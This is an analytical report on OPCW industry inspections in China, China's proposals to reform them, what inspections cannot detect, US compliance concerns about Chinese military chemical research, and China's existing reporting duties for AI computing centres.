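A Chinese company that fails to keep its production records risks only a warning and a small fine, while the government has to explain to the OPCW why it can't account for the chemicals. MIIT therefore has a strong reason to make sure that a plant's records are in order before the inspectors arrive. It gets at least five days' notice for an OCPF, but only two for a Schedule 2 site.

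## China's inspection record and its proposals for change

By the end of 2024, OPCW inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China, more than in any other country. The figure comes from *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office. Of these inspections, 508 were at civilian industrial facilities, and no other country had yet received 500 inspections of that kind. Most of the other 193 were presumably checks on chemical weapons that Japanese troops left in China at the end of the Second World War.

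Chinese officials quote both totals, and the larger one overstates how much attention chemical companies have received.

| Up to | All inspections in China | Industry inspections only |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 429 | – |
| End of 2016 | 467 | – |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 |
| March 2025 | 710 | – |
| March 2026 | – | More than 540 |

The March 2025 total is from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The latest is from Shen (2026), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, a speech to the OPCW's Executive Council. The two oldest totals are less certain. They differ by 38, but China reported 39 inspections for 2016.

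Inspectors visit the abandoned weapons to check that Japan is destroying them, so these visits provide no evidence about whether Chinese companies report their output honestly. The OPCW made 13 such inspections in China in 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and another seven between its Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

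Japan had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared abandoned chemical weapons by the end of January 2026, but the number declared had grown by more than 20,000 in thirteen months. The current destruction plan ends in 2027, and Japan has missed four deadlines. According to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), China's delegation said in November that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% this year. Inspections of these weapons will therefore probably keep adding to China's total for some time.

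### China's share of the world's inspections

China received 33 industry inspections a year for three consecutive years, according to China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* (November 2025). The statement does not name the years, but they were almost certainly 2023, 2024 and 2025. China had only 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022. If 33 of those were in 2022, only 42 would be left for the other four years, which seems low given that China had 27 in 2015 and 28 in 2016. Adding 33 inspections for 2025 to the 508 also gives 541, which fits Shen's "more than 540".

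On that assumption, China's share of the world's industry inspections looks like this:

| Period | Worldwide | In China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 27 | 11% |
| 2016 | 241 | 28 | 12% |
| 2018–2022 | 804 | 75 | 9% |
| 2023 | 196 | 33 | 17% |
| 2024 | 200 | 33 | 17% |
| 2025 | 200 | 33 | 17% |

About one in six industry inspections now takes place in China. The share rose partly because the OPCW carries out fewer inspections than before the pandemic, and partly because China receives more.

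The additional visits to China must have been to Schedule 2 sites. China already received the yearly maximum of 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in 2015 and 2016, so at least 13 of the 33 must have been under Schedules 1 and 2. China has only one Schedule 1 facility, so at least 12 were probably at Schedule 2 sites, compared with seven in 2015 and eight in 2016.

Inspections worldwide in 2024 covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 42 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 137 OCPFs. China therefore probably received more than a quarter of all Schedule 2 inspections that year, but at most 14% of those at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The worldwide numbers for 2025 were similar: 11, 49, 10 and 130, in the same order.

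China's figure for 2026 is not yet available. By the Council's session in March, the Secretariat had completed 45 of the year's 210 planned industry inspections, about as many as expected after ten weeks. If China receives another 33 this year, its industry total will be about 574.

### What "most inspected" measures

China is the most inspected country mainly because it has the most plants to inspect. In 2025, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. China received 33, more than seven times the average for the other 38, but this is weak evidence of how likely a particular Chinese plant is to be inspected.

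China declared 1,425 industrial facilities in March 2015, which is the best available count. If the number is still about the same, inspectors visit 2.3% of them a year. At that rate, visiting every facility once would take 43 years, even with no repeat visits.

About 80 British organisations declared plants in the 2024 round, and inspectors visited nine industrial sites in Britain that year. That is about 11%, nearly five times the Chinese rate, although China received almost four times as many inspections.

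The Chinese count is more than ten years old, and the industry may have grown or shrunk since then. If China now had only 1,000 declared facilities, its inspection rate would be 3.3%, still far below Britain's. With 2,000, it would be under 1.7%.

China's plants are also inspected less often, on average, than plants elsewhere. According to the OPCW, members had 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024. If 1,425 of these were in China, the country had 26% of the facilities but received 17% of the inspections. The inspection rate outside China was about 4.1%, not quite double the Chinese rate.

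The gap is probably larger for ordinary organic chemical plants than for Schedule 2 sites, which are not subject to the limit of 20. In 2015, China declared 1,211 Category Four facilities, which make up most of the OCPF class. Even if all 20 inspections under the limit went to these plants, each would have, on average, less than a 1.7% chance of a visit in a given year and about a 15% chance over ten years. The chance would be above average for higher-scoring plants.

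By comparison, officials in Chongqing planned to check 18% of the companies on their own list in 2025. City officials are probably much more likely than the OPCW to visit a typical Chinese company.

The cumulative total of 508 industry inspections equals only about 36% of the number of plants that China declared in 2015. The share of plants inspected must be lower, because inspectors return regularly to Schedule 2 sites.

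### Inspections during the pandemic

COVID-19 reduced the number of industry inspections worldwide from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number recovered only to 160 in 2022.

Inspections in China seem to have fallen even more sharply. China has published only the total for 2018 to 2022, which was 75. The OPCW did 241 industry inspections a year in 2018 and 2019, the same as in 2015 and 2016. If China again received 27 or 28 a year in 2018 and 2019, only about 20 would be left for 2020 to 2022. That would be around 6% of the world total for those three years, half China's usual share at the time. The main reason may be that China kept very strict entry rules until the end of 2022.

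In its 2023 position paper on industry verification, the People's Republic of China described several exceptions it had made to keep inspections going:

- It opened five temporary points of entry, in addition to the usual ones where inspectors land.
- It let inspectors work over two consecutive weeks.
- It let them combine visits to Schedule 2 plants in different provinces, even when the plants were far apart.
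- It let teams enter the country during official holidays.

China does not say how many inspections each exception made possible, so it is hard to tell how much the exceptions helped. But combined visits would have been especially useful when travel was difficult, because a team could go through the entry procedures once and inspect several plants before it left.

Other countries combine visits too. Worldwide, the number of trips on which a team inspected more than one site fell from 60 in 2019 to 20 in 2020, and was back up to 54 by 2024.

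China says in its position paper that these arrangements helped reduce the backlog of inspections. But a backlog of Schedule 2 visits evidently remained in 2023, since China asked the OPCW in the same paper for a way to clear it. Some of the additional inspections in China since then may have been visits that the pandemic had delayed.

### What China says inspectors found

According to China's position paper, every report from the 75 inspections between 2018 and 2022 showed that the country was faithfully meeting its obligations. In November 2025, China told the other members that it had received over 500 industry inspections "without a single issue requiring further attention". Four months later, Shen said there was "zero outstanding issue recorded".

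The last two claims may not mean the same thing. An "issue requiring further attention" is a serious declaration error, and it stays open only until the government corrects the declaration. If inspectors had found such an error at a Chinese plant and China had since corrected it, the November statement would be false, but Shen's could still be true.

Outsiders can't check either claim, because the OPCW keeps inspection reports confidential. But it does publish worldwide results, which make the stronger claim rather surprising. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 11 resulted in issues requiring further attention. At that rate, about 28 of China's 508 inspections would have resulted in such issues.

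It would be very surprising if more than 500 inspections had found no serious errors, especially since many took place before China introduced online filing in 2015 or its catalogue of organic chemicals in 2019. Still, the 2024 rate may not be typical of earlier years, and Chinese plants may well be better prepared than most. The licence conditions and MIIT's interest in tidy records could reduce the number of serious errors.

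A plainly false claim would be risky, though, because China made it in front of the Secretariat, which has the reports and would know if it was untrue. The claim seems more likely to be true in some narrower sense, for example that no such issue remains open, than to be invented.

Neither claim covers minor errors. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the government provide further information in its declarations. If that proportion applied in China, about 18 of its 33 inspections a year would end with such a recommendation. China could receive many of these recommendations and still truthfully report that it had no serious issues.

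Inspectors recorded no uncertainties anywhere in 2024, so having none that year, as China claims, does not distinguish it from other countries. Three inspections that year were at OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable, because of mistakes in their declarations. The OPCW does not name the countries.

### Fewer visits to flame-retardant plants

China's most specific proposal concerns Schedule 2 entry 2B04, the family of phosphorus chemicals that includes the two intermediates a glufosinate maker has to declare. It also includes some flame retardants, and demand for these has grown as manufacturers replace older ones that contain chlorine or bromine, which have raised environmental and health concerns.

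By 2023, plants that handle 2B04 chemicals made up 60 to 70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities, according to a Secretariat report that China cites in its position paper. China wants the OPCW to reassess the risk of these plants and reinspect them less often. It also wants the Secretariat to select Schedule 2 sites for reinspection strictly by risk, as the treaty requires, and to keep this separate from the random selection it uses for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

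There is a good case for this based on inspectors' time. In 2024, a Schedule 2 inspection took an average of 18 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), compared with just over eight for an OCPF inspection. If the OPCW skipped one repeat visit to a flame-retardant plant, it could use the time to inspect two OCPFs. Schedule 2 sites accounted for 21% of industry inspections that year but about a third of the inspectors' time.

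The case on grounds of risk is weaker. A chemical that shares a phosphorus-carbon bond with sarin and VX is still as useful for making a nerve agent, even though it is now common in textiles and building materials. If anything, wider use means more plants have large amounts of it. But many of these plants may make the same single product every year, and an inspector who returns to one of them after three years will probably learn little. The OPCW could reasonably visit such plants less often, as long as it kept returning to plants that change their products or sell to unusual customers.

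China also has an interest in this change, because the number of inspections there would probably fall if the OPCW made fewer repeat visits to 2B04 plants. Schedule 2 inspections are the only large class of industry inspection that can still increase in China, and they seem to have increased.

One of the treaty's guidelines for including a chemical in Schedule 2 is that industry does not make it in large commercial quantities. China argues in the paper that this is no longer true of some Schedule 2 chemicals, which companies now use widely in construction, textiles, pesticides and medicines. This related argument could have larger effects, though China asks for more research on the chemicals and does not propose moving any to another Schedule.

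If the members moved a chemical to Schedule 3, its makers would enter the random draw, and inspections of those in China would count towards the limit of 20. Companies that only process or consume the chemical would no longer have to declare that use, which would reduce oversight much more than less frequent visits would. The members are unlikely to make such a move soon, since they took twenty-two years to agree on their first changes to the Schedules.

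### Returning to plants inspected long ago

Another proposal deals with the shortage of OCPFs that inspectors have never visited. The Secretariat expected the number of countries with uninspected OCPFs to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years of China's paper. If it kept prioritizing uninspected plants, a growing share of its inspections would have to take place in those 30 countries.

China suggests that after a certain number of years, the OPCW should treat an inspected plant as if inspectors had never been there. It does not say how many years, but it cites a 2011 Council guideline that no country should go more than about eight years between industry inspections.

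Under the OPCW's current method, a plant inspected eleven years ago gets the same value for its last inspection as one that has never been inspected. But it remains in pool D, the separate pool for inspected plants, which gets only a small share of the visits. China's proposal would move it back into pools A, B and C, where it would compete with uninspected plants in the draw on its full score.

Suppose inspectors have visited all ten OCPFs in a small country, most recently twelve years ago. At present, the country can be drawn only for a return visit. If the time limit were ten years, all ten plants would go back into the main draw, three or four of them in pool A. Inspectors could then check whether a plant had changed its products or added equipment since the last visit.

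This proposal is less self-serving than the one on flame retardants. It would mainly affect which plants inspectors visit in other countries. It would not reduce the number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in China unless the draw started to select fewer than 20 Chinese sites.

For other return visits, China would give priority to plants where the first inspection found a serious issue or an uncertainty, and to those whose output or number of facilities had changed significantly. That seems sensible, although the OPCW would only learn of a change if the company declared it. By China's own account, few or none of its plants would get priority because of their past inspection results.

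The Secretariat already has a rule that reduces repeat visits to some sites. If a site belongs to both the Schedule 3 and OCPF classes and inspectors have visited it under one, the Secretariat counts it as previously inspected in both draws. China's proposal would limit how long an inspection counts.

### Burdens on companies and the Secretariat's powers

China also wants reform to avoid adding to the burden on industry. In its position paper, it asks for simpler procedures, particularly for trips that combine several sites, and for inspectors to evaluate their findings more consistently. It complains of "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" in these evaluations and wants a better way to settle disagreements so that they interfere less with production.

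Clearer standards would help companies as well as governments. Two inspection teams could reasonably disagree about whether two production units in one building are one plant or two. If one team records this as a minor correction and the other as a serious issue, a country's results depend partly on which inspectors it gets.

But a rule against any additional burden would also prevent some useful changes. For example, if OCPF declarations had to name the chemicals a site makes, inspectors would arrive better informed, but many companies would have more work. The extra work might be small in China, because MIIT already collects the names.

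China's position on the Secretariat's powers may matter more in the long run. China says that any temporary measure by the Secretariat must comply with the Convention and have a mandate from the Executive Council or the full conference of members. The OPCW still officially treats its method for selecting OCPFs as temporary, so this demand could affect basic parts of the system.

One reasonable argument for giving members this control is that they agreed to specific inspection rules, which the Secretariat should not be able to extend by calling a change temporary. But members can take a long time to agree. They still haven't settled how states' proposals should influence the choice of OCPFs to inspect.

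In *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also called on members to keep the tradition of deciding by consensus and complained that they now vote too readily. If the Council had to approve every temporary measure and always acted by consensus, any of its 41 members, including China when it has a seat, could block a change to inspections.

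Some of China's other suggestions would be easier to adopt. China asks the Secretariat to create a database of discrete organic chemicals for all members, like the catalogue it made for its own companies. It also wants common rules for declaring trade, including which country counts as the destination when a shipment passes through another, and which year a shipment belongs to if it leaves in one year and arrives in the next. According to the OPCW, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold that members reported for 2023 had discrepancies.

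China proposes that inspectors give priority to the riskier Schedule 2 plants when they take samples, because sampling equipment and chemicals are expensive to transport. This would change little in practice, since inspectors took samples in only six industry inspections worldwide in 2024. They did so in eleven a year in 2015 and 2016, and in none in 2021 and 2022. China also wants the OPCW to improve its sampling technology and use its new chemistry centre to train members for inspections that involve sampling.

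### China's recent statements and other members' views

China has continued to call for reform, but with less detail than in 2023. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told a UN meeting that the inspection system should become "more efficient, balanced and sustainable". In November, China asked the OPCW to match inspections more closely to the current state of the chemical industry. In March 2026, Shen used almost the same words as the ministry had at the UN, and said that China had contributed "some Chinese solutions". None of these statements includes a number of inspections or a timetable.

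China also has some financial influence over the outcome. According to *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Tan, 2025), China is the second-largest contributor to the OPCW and pays more than 20% of its budget. That is somewhat larger than China's share of industry inspections. But Tan cited the payments as evidence of China's support for the OPCW, not as a reason for fewer inspections.

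Neither the Secretariat nor other members seem to have published a direct reply to the position paper, but they have discussed several of the same subjects. Informal consultations in 2024 covered how Schedule 2 sites are assessed for risk and selected, how well the selection method for OCPFs performs, discrepancies in trade figures, and giving governments more notice before an inspection.

China wanted fewer Schedule 2 inspections, but the number worldwide rose from 42 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The increase may have come from the backlog or from first visits to new plants, which the treaty requires, so it doesn't show that the OPCW rejected the proposal on flame retardants. But any reduction in repeat visits to 2B04 plants has so far been too small to lower the total.

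Britain has concentrated on the number of inspections. In November 2025, the UK government welcomed the plan to return to 241 industry inspections in 2027 (*Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*). The British ambassador supported the increase again in March 2026 (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). The British and Chinese positions are compatible, since the OPCW could carry out more inspections and also choose them differently.

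The increase would probably affect China less than other countries. If China already receives 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year, any additional inspections of those types would have to take place in other countries, and only China's Schedule 2 plants could receive more. In 2015 and 2016, when the OPCW also carried out 241 industry inspections a year, China received fewer than it does now.

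The Secretariat may find it hard to carry out even the smaller plan for 2026. In March, the Director-General told the OPCW's Executive Council that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states were making inspections more difficult, and that the Secretariat might not be able to complete all 210 inspections if these conditions continued. The Director-General asked governments for more flexibility. Governments could, for example, arrange additional points of entry and combined visits to distant plants, as China did during the pandemic.

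## What the inspections cannot establish

China said in November 2025 that inspectors had never found a serious declaration error at a Chinese plant. If this is true, it is good evidence that China's declarations are correct, meaning that what they contain is true, but very weak evidence that they are complete, meaning that they contain every plant they should. If a company makes 5,000 tonnes of a solvent, reporting only 3,000 makes the declaration incorrect, and reporting nothing makes it incomplete.

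Routine inspections mainly test whether declarations are correct, because inspectors go only to sites that the government has declared. The UK government tells companies that an inspection's aim is "essentially to verify the accuracy" of the site's declaration. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative and says inspectors check what a state has declared.

### Why good results can't rule out missing plants

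Inspections can give a rough upper limit on the share of declared plants with serious errors. If inspectors picked 33 Chinese plants at random and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 9% of declared plants had one. The OPCW's selection isn't purely random, so the real limit is less exact, but it gets tighter with every inspection.

The inspections cannot show whether China left plants off its list, because the OPCW selects the plants it inspects from that list. The results would look the same whether China had left out no plants or five hundred.

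Inspectors find some omissions inside declared sites, such as an extra workshop or an intermediate that the company forgot to declare. They might also see invoices from a supplier that should have filed a declaration but hadn't. But they couldn't then visit the supplier, and the OPCW would have to ask China about it.

Governments may also leave out plants because they read the rules differently. A group of the OPCW's scientific advisers found in its *Final Report of SAB TWG on Verification as presented to SAB* that states were inconsistent in declaring sites that make mixtures containing DOCs or that make DOCs by biological processes. One state might declare a factory that makes citric acid by fermentation, while another leaves out an identical factory.

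The advisers suggested that the Secretariat visit national authorities to review how they collect data, and consider what it learned when deciding how often to inspect. Such visits would be a sensible addition in China, because the biggest doubt there is whether local offices look for small makers of ordinary organic chemicals. An inspector at a declared plant learns very little about that.

Weak laws are another cause of incomplete declarations. In the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the Secretariat counted 158 members with laws to carry out the treaty, but only 122 of them had laws covering all the basic measures. It said that such gaps "inevitably" raise the risk of incomplete declarations. China's laws already require the companies to report, so the harder task there is finding those that don't.

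### Trade figures, open sources and intelligence

The OPCW can look for undeclared activity by comparing trade figures. Suppose one country reports exporting 900 tonnes of thiodiglycol to China, and China reports importing 300. The other 600 tonnes might have gone to a buyer that China doesn't know about.

Most of these comparisons turn up mismatches for innocent reasons. There were discrepancies in 70% of the declarable transfers for 2023, so one more mismatch is little reason to suspect a hidden plant.

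The comparison also misses companies that buy their raw materials and sell their products within China. It covers only scheduled chemicals, because states don't declare trade in other DOCs, which most of China's declared plants make. In November 2023, OPCW members told the Director-General to report every year on the available information about transfers of scheduled chemicals. The reports should make the existing figures easier to use, but they don't add figures for any other chemicals.

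Open sources, such as company websites, pollution permits and satellite images, are more promising for ordinary chemical plants. A company that forgot to declare, or didn't know it had to, has no reason to hide its products from customers. But these sources usually show what a plant sells or could make, while whether a DOC site must be declared depends on what it made the previous year. A factory that advertises a capacity of 300 tonnes may have produced only 150. Outside researchers also can't easily tell which plants are undeclared, because the declarations are confidential.

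Other governments can contribute intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) accused Burma of failing to declare a mustard gas factory near Tonbo dating from the 1980s. American officials had shown Burma photographs of the factory's reactors and of workers filling bombs, and told the OPCW's Director-General of their conclusions. Burma's military still didn't admit to the programme, and the talks stopped after the coup of February 2021.

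Intelligence can identify a particular hidden site, but it can't make the government declare it. Intelligence agencies are much more likely to look for a weapons factory than for an undeclared maker of paint ingredients. Other members may not trust an accusation by a rival government, especially if that government keeps its evidence secret.

Syria's case shows that a declaration can stay incomplete for years despite close OPCW scrutiny. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and by October 2022 the OPCW's specialists had raised 24 problems with its weapons declaration, of which 20 were still unresolved. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (May 2026) described the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. By then Syria had a new government, which supported the search.

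### How a challenge inspection would work

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a challenge inspection can send inspectors to an undeclared site against the government's wishes. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory. Article IX limits the inspection to determining facts about possible non-compliance. The inspected state must let the team in and make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

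A request for a challenge inspection is very hard to block. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that stopping one takes the votes of three-quarters of the Executive Council's members, which is 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so China would need 31 other governments to vote to stop an inspection.

China would find it easier to avoid consequences afterwards. The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, for its other decisions on matters of substance. Fourteen members could therefore prevent it from acting on the inspectors' report just by withholding their votes.

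A challenge inspection would probably work well against a large undeclared chemical plant. The treaty gives the inspected state up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the team lands to provide access to the site. That is enough time for a few scientists to clear out a laboratory, but not for anyone to hide a plant that makes thousands of tonnes a year.

A country that requests an inspection has to name the site, so it must already have found the plant by some other means. Inspectors can't use the procedure to search a province for companies that never filed a declaration.

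### Why no country has requested one

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997, even though several have accused others of breaking it. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

American policy is part of the explanation. The State Department says governments should usually try to settle doubts about compliance through diplomacy first, and can request a challenge inspection later. The United States (2025) took this approach even with Sudan, which it had accused of using chemical weapons. In July 2025 it told the Executive Council that it welcomed Sudan's decision to set up its own committee to investigate, and called on Sudan to work with the OPCW.

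Diplomacy has often resolved less serious problems. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes that informal clarification, technical help and deadlines set by the Council worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria. Diplomacy has worked badly when a government refused to cooperate. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of Aleksei Navalny, an opposition leader. According to the State Department, Russia never gave a substantive answer.

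Governments seldom explain why they haven't requested an inspection, but the risks are fairly clear. A team that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the accused, even if the accused had moved the evidence. The Council can also make the accuser pay for the inspection if it decides the request was an abuse. The accuser may have to reveal how it knows about the site, and the accused may respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories.

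The lack of a precedent makes these problems worse, because the first request for a challenge inspection would look like an extraordinary escalation. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, urged member states to establish a precedent, partly for this reason. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) also proposes such a request, as an alternative to the air strikes that the United States and its allies carried out in April 2018.

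The OPCW says it keeps its inspectors ready for a challenge inspection. The possibility of one may deter some governments, but no one has requested one in almost thirty years, so it probably doesn't worry a company that has failed to submit a declaration.

### What the United States alleges about China

The State Department first reported in 2021 that it could not certify China's compliance with the Convention, and it has repeated this since. Its concern is military research on toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and on pharmaceutical-based agents, which are drugs such as fentanyl that could incapacitate or kill people if sprayed into the air. Russian forces used fentanyl derivatives in 2002 to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre.

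In 2022 the department said scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of these drugs and were making and testing some of them. It also said researchers at military medical institutions were identifying and testing "diverse families of potent toxins", which raised questions about the work's purpose.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) repeated the finding word for word. This time the department named fentanyl as an example and added details about military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. It no longer mentioned that the scientists were making and testing the drugs, but it tries not to repeat older information, so its view may not have changed.

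The 2025 edition went a little further, judging by passages quoted in The Washington Times (2025). According to the department, the Chinese military had shown interest in funding the "development and production" of pharmaceutical-based agents for a range of operations. Earlier editions had mentioned only scientists' interest. There does not seem to be a public 2026 edition.

The newspaper's claim that China "appears to be violating" the Convention is stronger than anything it quoted. In November 2024 the US under secretary of state for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, spoke only of "compliance concerns". The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), a companion report on other treaties, uses that term to mean that the government has reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations, but is too unsure of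 the facts or the law to reach a conclusion.

The United States is much more confident about some other countries. In both 2022 and 2024 it certified that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria were not complying. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) described the State Department as unable to reach a conclusion on China.

The department has published little that would help in judging the allegation. It doesn't name the institutes, give any quantities or claim that China has built a weapon. The treaty allows research on toxic chemicals for medicine and for protection against attack, and a military laboratory developing an antidote would also need to test the poison. The department says its classified reports contain more information, which may be more convincing.

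### China's replies and the OPCW's position

At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2023, American officials raised concerns with China about the possible development of aerosolised fentanyl. China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. If true, this addresses only part of the concern, because the treaty also prohibits developing chemical weapons, and the American allegation was about military research.

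China has also defended a legal position that worries the United States. In December 2021, the OPCW's members decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. China objected, arguing in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that the treaty lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose.

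The State Department treats the statement as reinforcing its concerns. The statement does suggest that China wants to keep the option open, or at least doesn't want other members to remove it by a vote. But a government can defend a legal right without having a secret programme, and China often objects when the OPCW decides by vote instead of consensus.

The United States and China have had few chances to discuss the details. An American official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had postponed the two countries' regular consultations on chemical and biological weapons since 2020. They did discuss China's compliance at broader arms control talks in Washington in November 2023.

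The OPCW does not seem to have taken a public position on the American allegation. The 2021 decision applies to every member and is not a finding about China. According to Trapp, the Secretariat supplies facts, while judging compliance is a political process in which the Council has the main role. He adds that the treaty is rather vague about who decides, and that some negotiators thought each state should judge for itself. The American finding is such a judgement and doesn't bind the OPCW.

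### Military research and civilian plants

The dispute over China's alleged military research has little to do with the industry declarations. Every Chinese chemical company could be reporting its output accurately even if the United States is right about the research.

The reporting thresholds are far too high to reveal work of this sort. Fentanyl is a DOC, so a site that made only fentanyl would not have to declare it unless it made more than 200 tonnes a year. A weapons programme would need only a tiny fraction of that. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, but laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research are exempt. Most other marine toxins aren't on the Schedules at all.

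China declares some military sites. Its first declarations, submitted in 1998, included former chemical weapons production facilities, according to the State Department. It also declares the Schedule 1 facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which makes small amounts of agents for defensive purposes. Inspectors can check what happens at that facility, but a visit there can't rule out weapons research at another institute. The State Department's public reports don't make clear whether the military institute it is worried about is the Institute of Chemical Defence.

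The US State Department alleges that China has never disclosed two former biological weapons facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao, in its yearly submissions under the Biological Weapons Convention. Those submissions are legally voluntary and no inspectors check them, so the allegation has little bearing on how well the chemical system works.

There seems to be no well-known public allegation that China has left large civilian plants out of its chemical declarations. The State Department's 2022 and 2024 findings on China include no such allegation. The department does make such accusations when it has grounds to. In 2022, it said that Burma had failed to declare three fertiliser plants and a methanol plant, all probably large enough to require declaration.

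This is modest evidence in China's favour. A very large undeclared plant would be visible to satellites, customers and competitors, and the United States would have a political motive to expose it. But four undeclared plants are much easier to notice in Burma than in a country that declares more than a thousand. A few dozen Chinese companies making 300 tonnes a year each could easily go undeclared without any foreign government knowing or caring.

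## What Chinese computing centres must already report

China has no single regulation that obliges companies to declare their computing capacity the way the 1995 regulations oblige them to declare chemicals. A company that owns or runs a large cluster of AI chips (a compute operator) reports to several authorities under separate rules. The most important authority is MIIT, which also handles the chemical declarations. Officials already ask for the number of racks, the efficiency of the power supply, and the number and origin of the chips. They collect the chip figures mainly through surveys with no stated fine, not under a permanent legal duty.

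### The licence to sell computing

Companies that sell computing to others have the firmest duty. The State Council's Telecommunications Regulations prohibit running a telecoms business without a licence. MIIT's catalogue of these businesses includes data-centre hosting and cloud services. A hosting company gets its licence from MIIT if it works in several provinces, or from the provincial communications administration if it works in one.

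MIIT's rules for these licences, the *电信业务经营许可管理办法* (2017), require every holder to file a report online in the first quarter of each year. The report covers the previous year's business, changes to the network and staff, service quality and security. The rules don't mention racks, power or chips, but they let the licensing office ask for other information and attach special requirements to a licence. So MIIT could probably add chip numbers to the yearly report without new legislation.

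A company that files a false report gets a warning and may have to pay 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, which is even less than the 50,000-yuan maximum for false chemical data. A company that files nothing gets a new deadline. If it misses that too, the licensing office puts it on a public list of bad operators until it files. Telecoms carriers must consider this list when deciding whether to give a company network access, so being on it could cost a hosting company more than the fine.

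Officials check randomly chosen licence holders by reviewing documents, visiting their premises or monitoring their networks. Companies that provide internet access must also verify their customers' identities and link their management systems to the regulator's. These two duties mainly help officials police websites, but they mean many hosting companies already know who their customers are and regularly send data to the state.

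A company that builds a cluster only to train its own models is not selling hosting, so it probably doesn't need this licence for the cluster. Large technology companies usually hold telecoms licences for their other services and have to file yearly reports, but those reports may contain little about any such cluster.

### Two surveys in early 2025

The surveys are much more specific. MIIT ordered a survey of the country's computing resources for 2024. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) told companies in the city to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks on MIIT's national computing platform. The notice, dated 6 January 2025, set a deadline of 13 January.

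A standard rack in this survey is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a centre with around 200 of these chips would have to register. This is a low threshold for AI, since developers train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Three months later, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency), MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered another survey. Shanghai's commission passed it on to telecoms, cloud and computing companies in *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). Companies had to describe every centre they had built, were building or planned to build in the city, as things stood at midnight on 31 March. The form covered:

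- investment, construction and operation
- computing capacity, the number of standard racks, and the share of racks with equipment in them
- the number of chips and the share made in China
- the share of green electricity, and the centre's designed power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total electricity use divided by the amount that its computing equipment uses.

Companies had five days from the date of the notice to return two stamped paper copies and a USB drive. The commission said it would trace bad data to its source and hold companies accountable, but it didn't specify a fine. It said companies generally couldn't change their figures after submitting them, so a company that discovered a mistake had little reason to report it. Chemical companies, by contrast, have a formal procedure for corrections.

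The government ran two overlapping surveys in four months, which is a little odd. Officials may not have trusted the first set of figures, or the NDRC may have wanted details that MIIT's register lacked. Both surveys show that the government can ask private companies how many AI chips they have, but they don't show how many companies answered accurately.

### From surveys to automated monitoring

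Surveys of this industry go out of date very quickly. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Information Daily. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, here at the 16-bit precision common in AI.) That is roughly the rated speed of 2.2 million H200s. The growth rate implies a total of about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, so companies have added almost two-thirds of the 2026 capacity since then, after both surveys.

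In January 2026, MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions and at "key" computing companies by the end of the year, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The regions and companies were to join in two batches, and MIIT wanted a procedure for checking the quality of the data. CCTV's report mentions no penalty and does not define a key company, so it is unclear whether a large private cluster can stay out.

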